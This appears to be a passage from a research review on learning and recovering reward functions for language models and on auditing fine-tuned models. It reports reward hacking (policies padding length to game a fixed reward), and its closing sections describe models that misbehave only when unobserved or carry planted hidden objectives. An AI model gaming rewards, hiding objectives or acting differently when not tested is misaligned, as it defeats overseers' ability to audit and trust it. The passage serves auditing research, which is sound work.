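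The most promising repair is to ask the model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. People may often repeat a misconception in casual writing but rarely endorse it in text that discusses whether it is true, and the question directs the model to text of that kind. But if most people who discuss the misconception also believe it, "Yes" will still be the more likely reply. Developers also have to decide to ask about correctness rather than, say, kindness. They can find out whether to trust the replies only by comparing them with judgements from elsewhere.

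None of this makes recovered rewards useless. It means that their real advantage is needing fewer human judgements, or cheaper ones, rather than none.

### A reward with named features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, show what such a saving could look like. They describe each answer by eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and another language model's scores for its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's own answers. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration.

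They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. Excluding ties, the model won 79.0% of comparisons after SFT and 85.8% after further training on the learned reward. Training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead gave 73.8%, so on this model the classifier had learned something useful about how the demonstrations combined the features. On a Gemma model the order reversed, with 61.8% for the learned reward and 75.9% for the average.

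The method needs no preference labels for the task, but it relies on human judgement to choose the features and demonstrations. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and its training very probably used human preferences.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Any learned reward only approximates what people want. If training optimises it too hard, the policy moves towards answers whose learned reward is too high. Earlier work found that true quality first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this pattern depends on the amount of preference data.

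Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N random answers is then typically about σ√(2 log N) above average. A policy with a KL budget of K can be about as selective as someone who picks the best of e^K answers, which limits its gain to σ√(2K). The data impose another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about any others. If a share p of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

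σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The lower of the two limits applies. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. Doubling the limit from its value at 600 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons it had labelled, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. With error-free labels, a curve based on √log M explained 97–99% of the variation in the highest true reward reached. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They did not test human preferences or train a policy.

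With no comparisons, M is zero, so the limit on the gain is also zero. The theorem assumes that the starting policy's probabilities contain no information about quality, so this doesn't prove that endogenous rewards are worthless. Their proponents believe the probabilities do contain such information. They are partly right, since likely answers are often good, but in the misconception example the probabilities favour the wrong answer. The theorem also suggests a KL budget of about log(pM) for deciding when to stop training, which a reward recovered without comparisons doesn't provide.

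Wiliński and colleagues measured over-optimisation of a reward learned from demonstrations. They started from the SFT model and either kept the classifier fixed or refitted it regularly to the policy's latest answers:

| | Fixed reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (demonstrations: 532 tokens) | 1,480 tokens | about 648 tokens |
| Chance that a demonstration outscores the policy's answer | 7.6% | about 54% |
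| Wins against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The classifier had learned that demonstrations tended to be longer than the policy's answers. When the classifier stayed fixed, the policy could keep raising its reward by writing more, and its answers eventually scored higher than the demonstrations it was supposed to imitate. Refitting the classifier stopped this because, once the answers were too long, extra length became a sign that the policy had written them.

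The eight named features made the problem easy to find because anyone could see the large positive weight on length. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the list, the fixed reward reached 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%, so knowing which feature to remove helped almost as much as refitting.

### Nothing outside to correct it

Refitting the reward works because the demonstrations are independent of the policy. When a model's reward comes from its own probabilities, there is no independent data to refit it to. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could therefore amplify a model's biases, and suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

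Occasional corrections would have to be very strong. If people checked a random 1% of answers and added a bonus to the true ones, the bonus would have to exceed 139 to overcome the misconception's lead of 1.39. A smaller bonus would be enough if the corrections also changed the reward for unchecked answers, but that would require a model trained on human judgements, which the endogenous reward was meant to replace.

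He and colleagues, who studied the collapse of self-derived rewards, distinguish them from rewards that come from an external source but still need no human labels. Unlabelled text is one such source. A model reasons about what comes next and earns a reward if it predicts the real continuation. It can't change the text, so it can't raise its reward simply by becoming more confident. In the misconception example, though, it would earn more by predicting the misconception.

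Another source is a check that is easier than the task itself. In early experiments by He and colleagues, models that verified their own answers to such tasks kept improving without the usual collapse. This is encouraging for mathematics and code, but less helpful for questions about what people value, where there is often no calculation to check.

### Recovering a reward that somebody knows

One of the main obstacles to inferring people's goals from their text is that we don't know how their goals and mistakes combine to produce it. Auditing avoids this obstacle when developers train a model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the training procedure is known. An auditor who can compare the model before and after training can use the formula for the optimal policy to recover the reward, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt.

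Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Insights from the Inverse*, using Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward. Their method trains a linear layer on the original model's internal representations to score non-toxic text above toxic text, and penalises the layer more when it gets the order wrong.

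Joselowitz and colleagues report up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences in their abstract, but their detailed results are 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, on a test set of 500 sentences, half of them toxic. These figures measure how well the recovered reward detects toxicity, which is not quite the same as how well it matches the reward used in training. The recovered reward was slightly more accurate than the classifier that supplied the training reward. An auditor would want to recover that classifier's mistakes too, because a model may have learned to exploit them. Joselowitz and colleagues also knew in advance to look for toxicity.

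Joselowitz and colleagues found the ambiguity that theory predicts. They saved a reward model after each of 60 training passes and compared eight that classified toxic text about equally well. Some gave toxic sentences very low scores, while others mainly gave harmless sentences high scores. They see this as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. For an audit it is a weakness, because only one reward was used in training.

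The larger model gave a clearer separation. Its recovered reward averaged −18.6 for toxic sentences and 7.1 for harmless ones, compared with 1.1 and 11.1 for the smaller model. With only two sizes, this can't establish a trend. Joselowitz and colleagues then trained the original models again on the recovered rewards and measured how often they wrote toxic continuations:

| | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
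|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Trained on the true reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
| Trained on a reward recovered from a badly trained model | 16.51% | 23.60% |

The result for the smaller model is convincing. The larger model's result provides little evidence, because even the true reward hardly reduced its toxicity. The bottom row shows that an audit can reveal failed training. For the smaller model, the reward recovered after a bad training run classified sentences with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

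### How sure can an auditor be?

Several of the same researchers later developed a method that also estimates how uncertain the recovered reward is. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) starts with a broad probability distribution over the weights of a linear reward and updates it using pairs of answers, one from the tuned model and one from the original. The result is a range of plausible rewards. On toxicity, the average of these rewards scored the tuned model's answer higher in 75.2% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On helpfulness, the result for the larger model was only slightly higher, at 72.9% against 72.5%.

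The uncertainty is useful for spotting unfamiliar text. The variance of the reward had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training examples. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the variance of a linear reward is a weighted sum of squared features, which grows automatically as the features move away from their average. An auditor can use the variance to see where the reward is extrapolating, but not to check whether the reward is right about familiar text.

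Bou and colleagues also split the data into five rounds and found that the range of plausible rewards was much narrower after five rounds than after a single-round fit. Accuracy barely changed (75.2% compared with 76.0%). Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive together or in parts, so splitting them can't remove ambiguity by itself. The range can narrow because there is more data, or because the approximation understates the uncertainty. The range also covers only linear rewards. If the true reward depends on something the features leave out, the auditor can become very confident in a wrong answer, as with the hurried writers.

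The rounds did matter when the reward was used for training. After one round, the average reward produced a model that avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. Training a model on a recovered reward can therefore expose faults that the reward's accuracy doesn't reveal.

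In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on pairs that the recovered reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They prove that adding constraints from these pairs leaves fewer possible rewards. But the constraints can also rule out the true reward, because a tuned model sometimes writes a more toxic answer than the original model did, and a constraint can force that answer to score higher.

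### What did fine-tuning change?

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test because it compares the recovered reward directly with the true one. The method mixes one answer from the tuned model with several from the original and trains a network to pick out the tuned model's answer. The best possible score for this task is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is DPO's implicit reward apart from its scale and a constant. The auditor needs only samples from the two models, not their probabilities.

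They trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models in turn. The recovered rewards agreed with the true ones on 84–88% of pairs. New models trained on the recovered rewards won 46–49% of comparisons with the original models, where 50% would mean a judge could not tell them apart.

Beigi and colleagues then split the recovered reward into interpretable features and looked for those that were unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking, where answers score well without being good. For a model trained to write overly long answers, they found 22 such features, linked to verbosity, repetition, needless caveats and padding. In a model that was too cautious, penalising the suspect features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% without weakening refusals of harmful ones.

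This is the best evidence that a recovered reward can help an audit. However, finding the suspect features takes roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so auditors must already know what kind of problem they are looking for. The comparison with the original model also misses anything the two models share. If both repeat a misconception 80% of the time, the log-ratio is zero and the audit does not detect the misconception.

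### Situations nobody sampled

An audit of this kind can detect frequent changes in behaviour, such as longer answers, more refusals or less toxic language, but rare changes are harder to detect. If a model behaves badly on one prompt in 10,000, an auditor who samples 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of seeing no example. Even one or two examples would barely affect a reward fitted to the whole sample, so the recovered reward would accurately describe the model's ordinary behaviour but not the rare bad behaviour.

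Auditing is harder if the misbehaviour depends on a condition that auditors never create. A model that misbehaved only when it judged that nobody was testing it would give test answers consistent with a harmless reward, and more testing under the same conditions wouldn't distinguish it from a harmless model. Even a perfectly recovered training reward wouldn't show that the model pursues that reward.

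Auditors can also look inside the model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes tests on models with planted objectives, such as promoting a brand of mousse cake. The objectives showed in answers to the audit prompts but not in answers to ordinary ones, so a reward recovered from the ordinary answers would have missed them. The researchers compared the models' internal features on the two sets of answers and found features linked directly to the brand. Suppressing the features they found removed the planted behaviour. These features identified the objective much more specifically than a score for whole answers could, but finding them depended on having prompts that brought the objective out.
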